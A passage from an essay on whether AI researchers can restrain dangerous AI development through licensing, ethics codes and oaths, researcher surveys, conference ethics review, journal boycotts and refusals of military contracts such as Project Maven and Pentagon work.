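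Sharma argues that a company couldn't order licensed engineers to break their profession's rules, just as a hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean giving bad care. If the profession banned the release of highly capable open-source models, Meta couldn't make its engineers release one. This is the best part of the proposal because the ban would also apply to anyone Meta hired to replace them.

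But an engineer in a large team may not know enough to refuse. Sharma's answer draws on the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The American Society of Civil Engineers held the engineer who approved the design with a seal responsible for all of it. An AI engineer could similarly have to approve a product and answer for every part of it.

If the law required a licensed engineer's signature, one engineer's refusal could hold up a release until the company found someone else to sign. With 100 eligible engineers, each with an independent 1% chance of agreeing, the company would have about a 63% chance of finding one. The licensing board would therefore need to punish bad approvals reliably. Medical boards' record on doctors' involvement in executions gives little reason to expect reliable punishment when powerful employers want the work done.

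### What AI still lacks

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that medicine had much more than licences to support its ethics. By then at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought principles worked in medicine because of four things that AI development lacked. Some of those gaps have since narrowed.

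| What medicine has | AI development in 2019 | Change since |
|---|---|---|
| A common aim and a duty to put patients first | Developers served employers whose interests could conflict with the public's | Little: engineers still owe users no general duty of this kind |
| A long history of shared norms | No single profession, and people from many backgrounds | Little |
| Proven ways to turn principles into practice | Few | Some: the US government published a framework for managing AI risks in 2023, and frontier companies test models for dangerous capabilities |
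| Legal and professional accountability | Weak | Some for companies, almost none for individual engineers |

Methods have improved, but only to a limited extent. Sharma calls the current standards threadbare compared with psychiatry's diagnostic manual, one version of which took thousands of experts six years to produce. Tests for dangerous capabilities give engineers something more definite to enforce than a promise to be careful, but companies still design many of the tests themselves.

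Accountability has improved mostly through laws aimed at companies. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A California law passed the same year requires large developers to publish their safety plans. These laws may restrain companies more effectively than a licence could, because executives usually decide what to build. They offer much less help to an engineer who wants to refuse a dangerous but legal project.

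Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, but also wanted ethics to apply to organisations as well as individuals. That combination makes sense because a licence without rules for companies would leave engineers to resist their employers largely alone, and laws that punished only companies would give engineers little protection when they refused dangerous work.

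## Experiments on codes and oaths, and surveys of AI researchers

Licensing requires legislation, but any professional society can write a code of ethics or ask its members to swear an oath. If codes and oaths changed behaviour on their own, AI researchers could restrain themselves without boards, hearings or penalties. Several experiments have tested whether codes or oaths have this effect, including one on programmers that used the ACM's code.

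### A test of the ACM code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 situations. Most came from dilemmas programmers had posted on an online forum. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text. For each situation, participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

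In one situation, a developer could download company source code to a personal drive to finish work at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code of ethics. Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals.

This is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. With about 50 professionals in each group, a single comparison would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of nearly 30 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. In another situation, about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first action, compared with 50% of the rest. That gap was not significant after McNamara and colleagues corrected for running eleven tests.

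The control group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a particular code with a general appeal to ethics. The code may have added little because participants already had ethics in mind. They also faced no penalty for ignoring the code, and they reported only what they intended to do.

One result did stand out, in a situation resembling the Volkswagen scandal, where engineers wrote software that cheated on emissions tests. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing. Those who didn't mention it may have been less interested in ethics to begin with. Or the scandal may have deterred students by reminding them of enforcement, since Volkswagen was caught and paid some $30 billion.

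Results in other fields are mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments with simulated decisions in which people behaved better when they had a code, and others in which a code made no difference.

### Oaths and honour codes

In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people lie less if they sign an honesty declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. For some years this was the best-known result in this area. In 2020 the same researchers and others published replications in which the position of the signature made no difference. A year later the blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in the original paper's field study of car insurance customers, and the journal retracted the paper.

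The retraction discredits one claim about where people sign, but leaves open whether promising to be honest has any effect. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who could earn more in an online game by under-reporting their income for tax. Ten of the 21 oaths they tried raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Some oaths therefore make people slightly more honest, at least for a few minutes and when small sums are at stake.

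American colleges with honour codes offer a longer test. Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 colleges in the early 1990s, and students at colleges with codes admitted to less cheating. However, the strongest predictor of students' own cheating was what they believed about their classmates' cheating. Many of these colleges also expect students to report each other and have students judge the cases, so an honour code usually includes some enforcement. Students who dislike such rules can apply elsewhere, which may partly explain the difference between colleges.

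The Dutch bankers' oath raises the same difficulty. Since 2015 everyone who works for a bank in the Netherlands has had to take it, and a disciplinary body can fine those who break the accompanying rules or bar them from the industry. Because the oath and the penalties took effect together, researchers could not tell which of them caused any change in bankers' conduct after 2015.

In *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (2021), Siafakas proposed an oath backed by penalties, such as losing the right to work in the field, but did not test one. The oath also commits scientists to share their knowledge with colleagues to make AI safe. A researcher who had found a dangerous technique would have to decide whether that commitment was a reason to publish it or to keep quiet.

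### Small temptations and large ones

An oath can deter people through guilt, which has one advantage over a disciplinary committee because people always know when they have broken their own word. The chance of detection in the inequality p × S > G is therefore 1, and someone keeps the promise as long as the guilt would feel worse than the gain is worth. If breaking an oath feels as bad as losing $50, the oath will stop a person from cheating for $5 in a laboratory, but the guilt would not outweigh the $100,000 that the start-up offered Lena. The experiments test only small gains, and no university is likely to pay for one with gains as large as Lena's offer.

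Most of the experiments also concern lying or cheating, which nearly everybody agrees is wrong. Lena thinks the rule against self-copying models is silly, so she may feel no guilt about breaking it.

Temptations with a career at stake tend to arrive gradually. An engineer might join a company to work on safety tests, help with a training run because a colleague is ill, and find two years later that the job consists of building what the tests were meant to catch, without ever having faced an explicit choice between the two. Vignettes deliberately leave out this gradual change to make answers comparable. They also leave out the pressure from a boss, a mortgage and colleagues who have already agreed to do the work.

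Codes may be useful even if they don't change anyone's mind. Members can learn from a code what the society might punish, and an engineer can cite it when refusing an order. Both uses depend on members agreeing about which work is dangerous.

### How many researchers see a catastrophic hazard

AI researchers' answers about risk depend heavily on the form of the question. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked for a probability of extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, let respondents name any worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) measured respondents' agreement with a set of statements.

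| Survey | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 researchers in 2023, a 15% response | Probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, from the 1,321 who got this wording |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI preprints in summer 2024, 4.3% of those invited | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Malicious use 10.6%, misinformation 8.8%, alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% |
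| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | 111 AI experts | Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agree |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | The same experts | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% agree |

The first two rows are consistent, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which already exists. O'Donovan and colleagues treat their 3% as a corrective to talk of extinction, but it shows only that few researchers rank that danger first, not how many think it is real. In the last two rows, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

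Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich objected that many of its questions took the view of people who expect doom. If others like Dietterich also stayed away, the results would overstate concern. About 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Had worried researchers been three times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be about 18%, which is lower but still a lot of people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes efforts to reduce this bias, and points out that the 2024 survey had a much lower response rate. (The 7.6% that O’Donovan and colleagues report counts everyone who started the questionnaire.)

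In a newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is a far lower bar than extinction. The experts came from industry, universities, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). Many of them don't build models, so they are not in a position to refuse to build one.

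### Slowing down, publishing and military work

Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reported that 40% of researchers in the 2024 survey disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that by November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion has probably moved towards restraint, since AI advanced a great deal between the surveys, but the two questions are too different to measure the shift. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who might accept a few months' delay with people who want a ban, and a professional body would have to choose one norm for all of them.

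AI researchers seem to prefer conditions to bans. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed about 250 of them about AI that has experiences of its own. On a scale where negative numbers mean disagreement, their answers averaged −0.91 on whether governments should ban such systems, −0.70 on whether developers should never build them, and +0.79 on whether developers should put safeguards in place now. The topic is narrow, and someone who opposes a ban on conscious machines might support one on self-copying models. But the pattern fits a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which O’Donovan and colleagues summarise. About 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, nearly twice the share among the public. People who see large benefits in a technology have a reason to keep working on it despite the risks.

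Limits on publication have less support, at least for finished models. Most researchers in the 2024 survey wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which usually means that anyone can download and modify them. The survey did not define the term, so some may have meant a more limited form of openness. An earlier survey, of 524 leading researchers in autumn 2019, found a strong majority in favour of reviewing papers for possible harms before publication. These views are compatible, since reviewers can hold back the rare dangerous paper while most work stays open. But a norm against releasing the most capable models would conflict with what most of the 2024 respondents said they wanted.

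The 2019 respondents overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to other military uses such as logistics. On military AI, the 2024 survey covered only government funding, and researchers were much less enthusiastic about funding it than about funding AI for health or education. So researchers agree most about the weapons themselves, but much military AI is software that could be used either for weapons or for other military purposes.

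### Frontier companies and everyone else

More than three-quarters of the 2024 respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey provides little evidence about the people whose refusal would matter most. Respondents in firms were more likely than the others to think the public worries too much about AI, but "firms" covers everything from frontier companies to businesses that use AI to sort invoices.

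Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers came from several universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical that automation would lead to explosive progress. Interviewees at OpenAI and Anthropic told the newsletter The Attack Surface that discussions of AI improving itself regularly reach lead researchers and chief executives.

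Twenty-five hand-picked researchers can't represent a field of many thousands. Still, of all the survey findings here, this one comes closest to identifying a particular kind of work that practitioners consider dangerous, which the first of the seven conditions requires. Some of these researchers work for employers that are trying to do that work. Field and colleagues also found that the researchers disagreed about how soon it would happen and how to govern it.

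### From answers to refusals

Survey respondents give up nothing by saying they would refuse dangerous work, and the answer makes them look principled. Many will also never be offered such work. A researcher who builds tools for reading X-rays can reject autonomous weapons as easily as an astronomer could reject funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars") in 1985.

Even signing a public statement can feel risky. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 withheld their names, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). The statement did not commit anyone to stop working. Resigning, as one Anthropic researcher did that September (Fortune, 2026), is a much greater sacrifice.

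Researchers may also conclude that refusing is pointless. In the 2024 survey, 51% thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, was inevitable. They were more likely than the others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, though only 5% did. They were also much more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible. Someone who thinks dangerous AI will be built anyway can easily decide that their own team should build it because they would be careful.

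Suppose 60% of 1,000 researchers say in a survey that they would refuse a certain project, and a company then approaches the 200 who have the right skills. If the same share of those 200 said they would refuse, that is 120 people. If half of them change their minds when they see the salary, 60 refuse, or 30% of the people the company wanted. If the company can replace nine in ten of those who refuse, as in the earlier example, it loses only 3% of its labour.

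The halving is a guess. Surveys could give a better estimate by asking people whether they have ever been offered work they thought dangerous, what it paid, and whether they took it. The British survey that Belfield cited is small and old, but it counts people who had actually left a company over a product they thought harmful.

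## Conferences and journals as gatekeepers in machine learning

A researcher who would never turn down a job over safety may still change a paper to get it accepted. The three leading general conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Publications in top venues often have a significant effect on careers, according to *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process*.

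Conference organisers can attach conditions to accepting a paper. They are also well placed to notice a breach, because authors send them the evidence, but only for work that authors want to publish.

### Ethics review at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS first told authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. If a flagged paper had strong technical reviews, a second group with expertise in ethics assessed it.

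The NeurIPS organisers were unclear about what would count against a paper. They promised in one place not to reject a paper solely for its impact statement, but warned in another that they might reject papers for ethical reasons (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*). Thirteen papers went to ethics review. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*).

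Even four rejections drew a protest from the machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos. In a Twitter post quoted by *scientific conferences in the business of policing the perceived ethics* (2020), he asked, "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?" Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at Accenture, replied that such critics lacked the humility to admit they had no skill in qualitative work. Her reply doesn't answer his question about bias, which was a fair one.

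In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive", and the organisers' figures fit that description.

| Conference | Submissions | Papers flagged | Decisions on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
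| NeurIPS 2020 | Over 9,400 | 13 sent to ethics review | 4 rejections, 7 conditional acceptances |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 1 rejection, 8 conditional acceptances |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500, depending on the count | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for 4 dataset papers |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | No figure given |
| ICLR 2026 | About 20,000 | 1,100 | No figure given |

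*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports the 2022 decisions, and NeurIPS (2023) gives the 2023 figures. In the first two years of ethics review, NeurIPS rejected five of about 18,500 main-track papers on ethical grounds, and one dataset paper partly on those grounds. All eight papers that it accepted conditionally in 2021 were eventually accepted in full.

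Authors could hardly have predicted which papers reviewers would flag for ethical issues. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. A paper flagged by one committee therefore had roughly a one-in-seven chance of being flagged by the other. Many flags were also mistaken. For 61% of the papers that two ethics reviewers read, at least one reviewer found no ethical issue. Late in the process, the organisers also searched for keywords and found surveillance and face-generation papers that reviewers had missed.

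Most of the flags concerned privacy, consent, bias, plagiarism or harmful applications such as surveillance. The item closest to a dangerous capability on the 2021 list of common problems was publishing an attack on a working system without first telling its owners.

### Whether authors changed their research

Few rejections would be good news if authors had made their work safer to avoid them, but one study suggests that most don't make such changes even after a rejection or withdrawal. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) uses ICLR's public record of all submissions and reviews to follow flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn. Of the 446 that later reappeared in public, 217 had no changes related to the ethical concern, and another 153 had changed mainly in how they discussed it. Only 76, or 17%, had different methods or procedures,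 such as new safety tests or the removal of people's identities from a dataset.

Nishi and colleagues also read 25 complete review histories. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. The reviewers seem to have enforced compliance without persuading the authors.

The 17% figure has two weaknesses as a measure. It leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. If 100 authors had done so, the share that changed course would rise to about 32%. And if ICLR's reviewers flagged papers as inconsistently as NeurIPS's reviewers did, many authors were right to change nothing.

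Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flags, so that they can't escape an ethical concern by moving to another conference. They would also like ethics review to start before the experiments do. Earlier review would do more about dangerous work, since a reviewer of a finished paper can't prevent an experiment that has already taken place. But it would require researchers to show their plans to a conference months before they had anything to publish.

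### The rules in force in 2026

NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics in 2023. The one firm rule about dangerous work in its 2026 handbook is that NeurIPS refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems" (NeurIPS, 2026). The other safety provisions are less strict. Authors should consider whether people could use their technology to injure or kill, and should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. Lena could submit a paper on self-copying models as long as she had considered the risks and kept the model under control.

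The penalties are severe on paper and resemble those of the ACM. NeurIPS may revoke a publication, inform the author's institution, share the author's name with sister conferences and impose sanctions at future meetings. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* similarly provides for a list of violators that other venues can request. Yet in its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) described their work as "not a disciplinary or punitive process" and reserved rejection for rare, gross violations. It had invited researchers whose papers were rejected in the past to revise and resubmit them.

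NeurIPS has been much firmer where the law is involved. In March 2026 it announced that it could not provide peer review or publication to people representing organisations under US sanctions, which provoked a backlash among Chinese academics, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). A conference can evidently exclude whole companies. Doing so for safety reasons, without a legal duty, would probably provoke at least as much anger, and the excluded researchers could submit their papers elsewhere.

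### The boycott of a Nature journal

Researchers can also refuse to submit papers to a publisher or review for it. In 2018 Springer Nature was preparing to launch *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that would charge readers for access. Thomas Dietterich organised a petition whose signers promised not to submit to, review for or edit the journal. More than 2,000 people signed within days, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018). By mid-May about 3,000 had signed, mostly academics, according to a *Science* article quoted in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018). The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018) reported 23 signers at DeepMind.

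Machine learning researchers can therefore organise quickly, across universities and at least one frontier company, when they agree and have little to lose. The researchers who pledged in 2018 not to publish in a new journal were giving up one that had not yet printed an issue, and the field already had free places to publish. In 2001, editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned together and started a free rival. Anyone who broke the 2018 pledge by publishing in the new journal would do so under their own name.

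The journal launched in January 2019 anyway and has kept publishing. It needed only a small fraction of the world's AI researchers to write for it, so it still had plenty of potential authors after thousands refused.

### GPT-2 and the attempt to make withholding normal

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but held back the largest one because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It called this a staged release and hoped to start a discussion about when AI researchers should withhold their work. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse.

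Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some complained that withholding the model kept outsiders from studying it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version and planned to release it, but people at OpenAI and elsewhere persuaded him not to. In August two young computer scientists from Brown University released a copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Leahy's restraint therefore delayed a release by a few weeks at most, much as one would expect from the unilateralist's curse.

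Journal and conference editors cannot stop researchers from releasing a dangerous model, because anyone can put one online. The wartime committee that censored fission papers succeeded because nearly all important American physics went through one journal.

Withholding did become common at frontier companies, but they had commercial reasons for it, which makes it poor evidence of a norm. In 2020 OpenAI described its next model, GPT-3, in a long paper that won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, but sold access to the model instead of releasing it. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training data, citing competition as well as safety. A company that profits from secrecy has reason to withhold such details even without pressure from colleagues. Companies released their models when openness suited them better. Meta and several Chinese developers did so repeatedly, and OpenAI itself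 published models for download in August 2025.

GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, which may have weakened the norm of holding back risky models. People who remember a false alarm are less likely to show restraint the next time. But the staged release had few downsides, and OpenAI could not have known in February 2019 how little misuse there would be by November.

### Submission caps at STOC and on arXiv

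By 2026 AI tools had made papers so easy to produce that organisers started limiting how many each person could submit. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, announced the strictest rules. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets a limit of five submissions per author for the 2027 meeting, ends anonymous submission and makes every submitted paper public. Authors must also send a video of one of them explaining the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

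The conference's rules are a real example of enforcement. The 99 members of the programme committee debated them at length and adopted them by vote, and they apply even to authors who disagree with them. Breaches are easy to spot because anyone can count how often a name appears on a public list, but most safety norms would be harder to check.

The rules did not keep submissions down, however. STOC had received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027, with perhaps many more without the new policies. The public list for STOC has 1,665. There might have been even more without the cap, but it applies only to each person's submissions to one conference, so an author with a sixth paper can submit it elsewhere.

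arXiv, the preprint server that most machine learning researchers use, has a wider reach than any conference. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that from 1 October each person could submit two papers a month, as a stopgap while arXiv improved its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. In October they rose again, to a record 42,152, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported.

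That is an increase of 4.4% in a month, compared with an average of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month is weak evidence, since submissions vary with the academic calendar. But the cap was never likely to restrict submissions much, because about 21,000 people submitting two papers each could account for the whole October total. The blogger telescoper (2026) also pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting.

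The growth in submissions also makes ethics review harder. STOC's organisers put the number of submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, three times the previous year's. If reviewers flagged the same share as in 2026, about 3,300 papers would need an ethics review. With two ethics reviewers per paper and five papers per reviewer, ICLR would need about 1,300 ethics reviewers, compared with the 396 that NeurIPS recruited in 2023.

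### Companies that do not need acceptance

Conferences and journals have the least power over the work that matters most for safety. Frontier companies publish little about how they build their most capable models, and a conference can't reject a paper that was never submitted. A company can train a model, sell access to it and announce the results on its own website. A conference might learn about a dangerous training run only if an employee leaked it.

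But the companies need researchers, and many researchers care about their standing in the field. In 2018 DeepMind let its staff choose where to publish. Staff of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic still submit to academic conferences, and ITCS, another theory conference, has accepted some of their papers for 2027. If the main conferences barred everyone who had worked on a certain kind of model, a new graduate would have to weigh a frontier company's salary against the loss of a public career, and some would work elsewhere.

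If 200 researchers each demanded an extra $50,000 a year to give up conferences, the total would be $10 million a year, which a frontier company could easily pay. The company could also give the forbidden work to people who no longer want to publish, and let the others keep presenting papers on other topics. A ban on the few researchers the company could not replace would hurt it more, but their reputations depend least on another conference paper. For many of them, having built a famous model probably counts for more among their peers.

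## AI researchers' refusals of military work

Although frontier companies can do without conference papers, they need staff to build models. AI researchers have used that dependence mainly to oppose military work, starting with weapons that no country had yet admitted to building.

### The 2015 letter and the KAIST boycott

In early 2013 activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought a treaty against autonomous weapons. By the end of the year governments had agreed to discuss such weapons under an existing arms convention. The 4,500 researchers who signed the July 2015 open letter also called for a ban, but didn't pledge to refuse any work. Belfield thought the AI community had put the weapons firmly on the diplomatic agenda, but had neither won a ban nor blocked military research.

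In 2018, 50 researchers refused to collaborate with KAIST because of a centre it ran with Hanwha Systems, a leading South Korean arms company. Within days, KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott. The promise was easy to make, because KAIST denied ever having planned such weapons and did not have to give up defence research. No breach seems to have come to light since, but nobody outside the university was checking.

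### Project Maven and Google's pledge

In March 2018 news broke that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* gives the total as 4,000. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out developing AI designed to cause harm, or surveillance that violated international norms. In October it also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a much larger Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

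This is still the clearest victory AI workers have won over a military contract, but it didn't stop the work. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over Maven, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. By 2026 the military could use the system to choose a target, plan an attack and carry it out. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* cites an estimate that Maven let 20 people do targeting work that once required 2,000. Maven also used Anthropic's model, Claude. Changing contractors may have delayed Maven a little, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

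Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. In early 2025 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and another executive announced a new policy that no longer ruled out applications "likely to cause harm". Management could make this change without asking the staff who had won the pledge, because it was a company policy.

By then Google had also become less tolerant of protest. It and Amazon had signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government in 2021, and in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against its work for Israel. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, writes that technology companies have begun accepting contract clauses that bar them from cancelling because of pressure from workers. Petitions against such contracts are much less likely to succeed, because management has already given up the power to agree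 to them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a frontier company, Anthropic, itself refused the Pentagon. It had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the military from using Claude to run lethal autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans.

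In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Lovely reports that the government had previously used this label only for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

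A promise to obey the law did not satisfy Anthropic because the law allows a good deal of surveillance. In a leaked memo quoted by Lovely, Amodei explained that the government can legally buy location records and other private data about Americans, then use AI to build profiles of them. Near the end of the talks, officials offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei found this very suspicious because the phrase covered the use that most worried Anthropic.

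Anthropic says that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as "unlawful retaliation". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing.

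Few groups of employees could survive a penalty of this size, but Anthropic bore the loss and its engineers kept their salaries. Practitioners who can get their employer to adopt a norm as policy therefore give up much less than those who resign.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In late February, while the Pentagon was negotiating with both Google and OpenAI, employees of the two companies published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signers on 27 February, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. Lovely later reported nearly 1,000 from Google and over 100 from OpenAI.

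The Google and OpenAI employees who signed the open letter wanted each company to know where the others stood, because they thought officials were telling each one that the others would give in. They wrote, "that strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

Their reasoning is sound. Suppose the Pentagon will drop its demand if a company and its two rivals all refuse. The company gains 100 if that happens, loses 300 if it refuses and either rival accepts, and gains or loses nothing if it accepts. It should refuse only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that both rivals will refuse. If it thinks each rival is 85% likely to refuse, independently of the other, the chance that both will is about 72%, so it accepts. All three companies could accept for this reason, even though each would prefer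 that they all refused.

A letter can make each company more confident in the others, but this one mostly showed the views of people who have no authority to sign contracts. The signers also didn't say what they would do if their leaders accepted. If a few hundred of them had promised to stop work on the next model, executives would have had another consequence to consider.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", and OpenAI soon said it was amending the contract. According to the Center for AI Safety, the eventual contract allows autonomous kill chains, in which software could carry out every step from choosing a target to attacking it. In a July letter to AI companies, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) argued that the Pentagon could use their technology in almost any way it could plausibly call lawful.

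More than 100 of Google's AI employees asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits on military work as Anthropic's, according to The Decoder. In April more than 560 employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, because harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported that the signers included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. Google still signed a classified agreement that month allowing "any lawful use". SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services agreed to similar terms.

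### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's British staff then tried to organise more permanently. On 5 May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. News reports said that 98% had voted to unionise, but Particle News describes this as an internal CWU vote, so it doesn't show how many employees outside the union agreed.

The organisers wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Google declined to recognise the unions but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

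Some workers were considering "research strikes" if Google refused their demands. They would stop work likely to improve core products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model, but continue with minor updates so that managers wouldn't notice.

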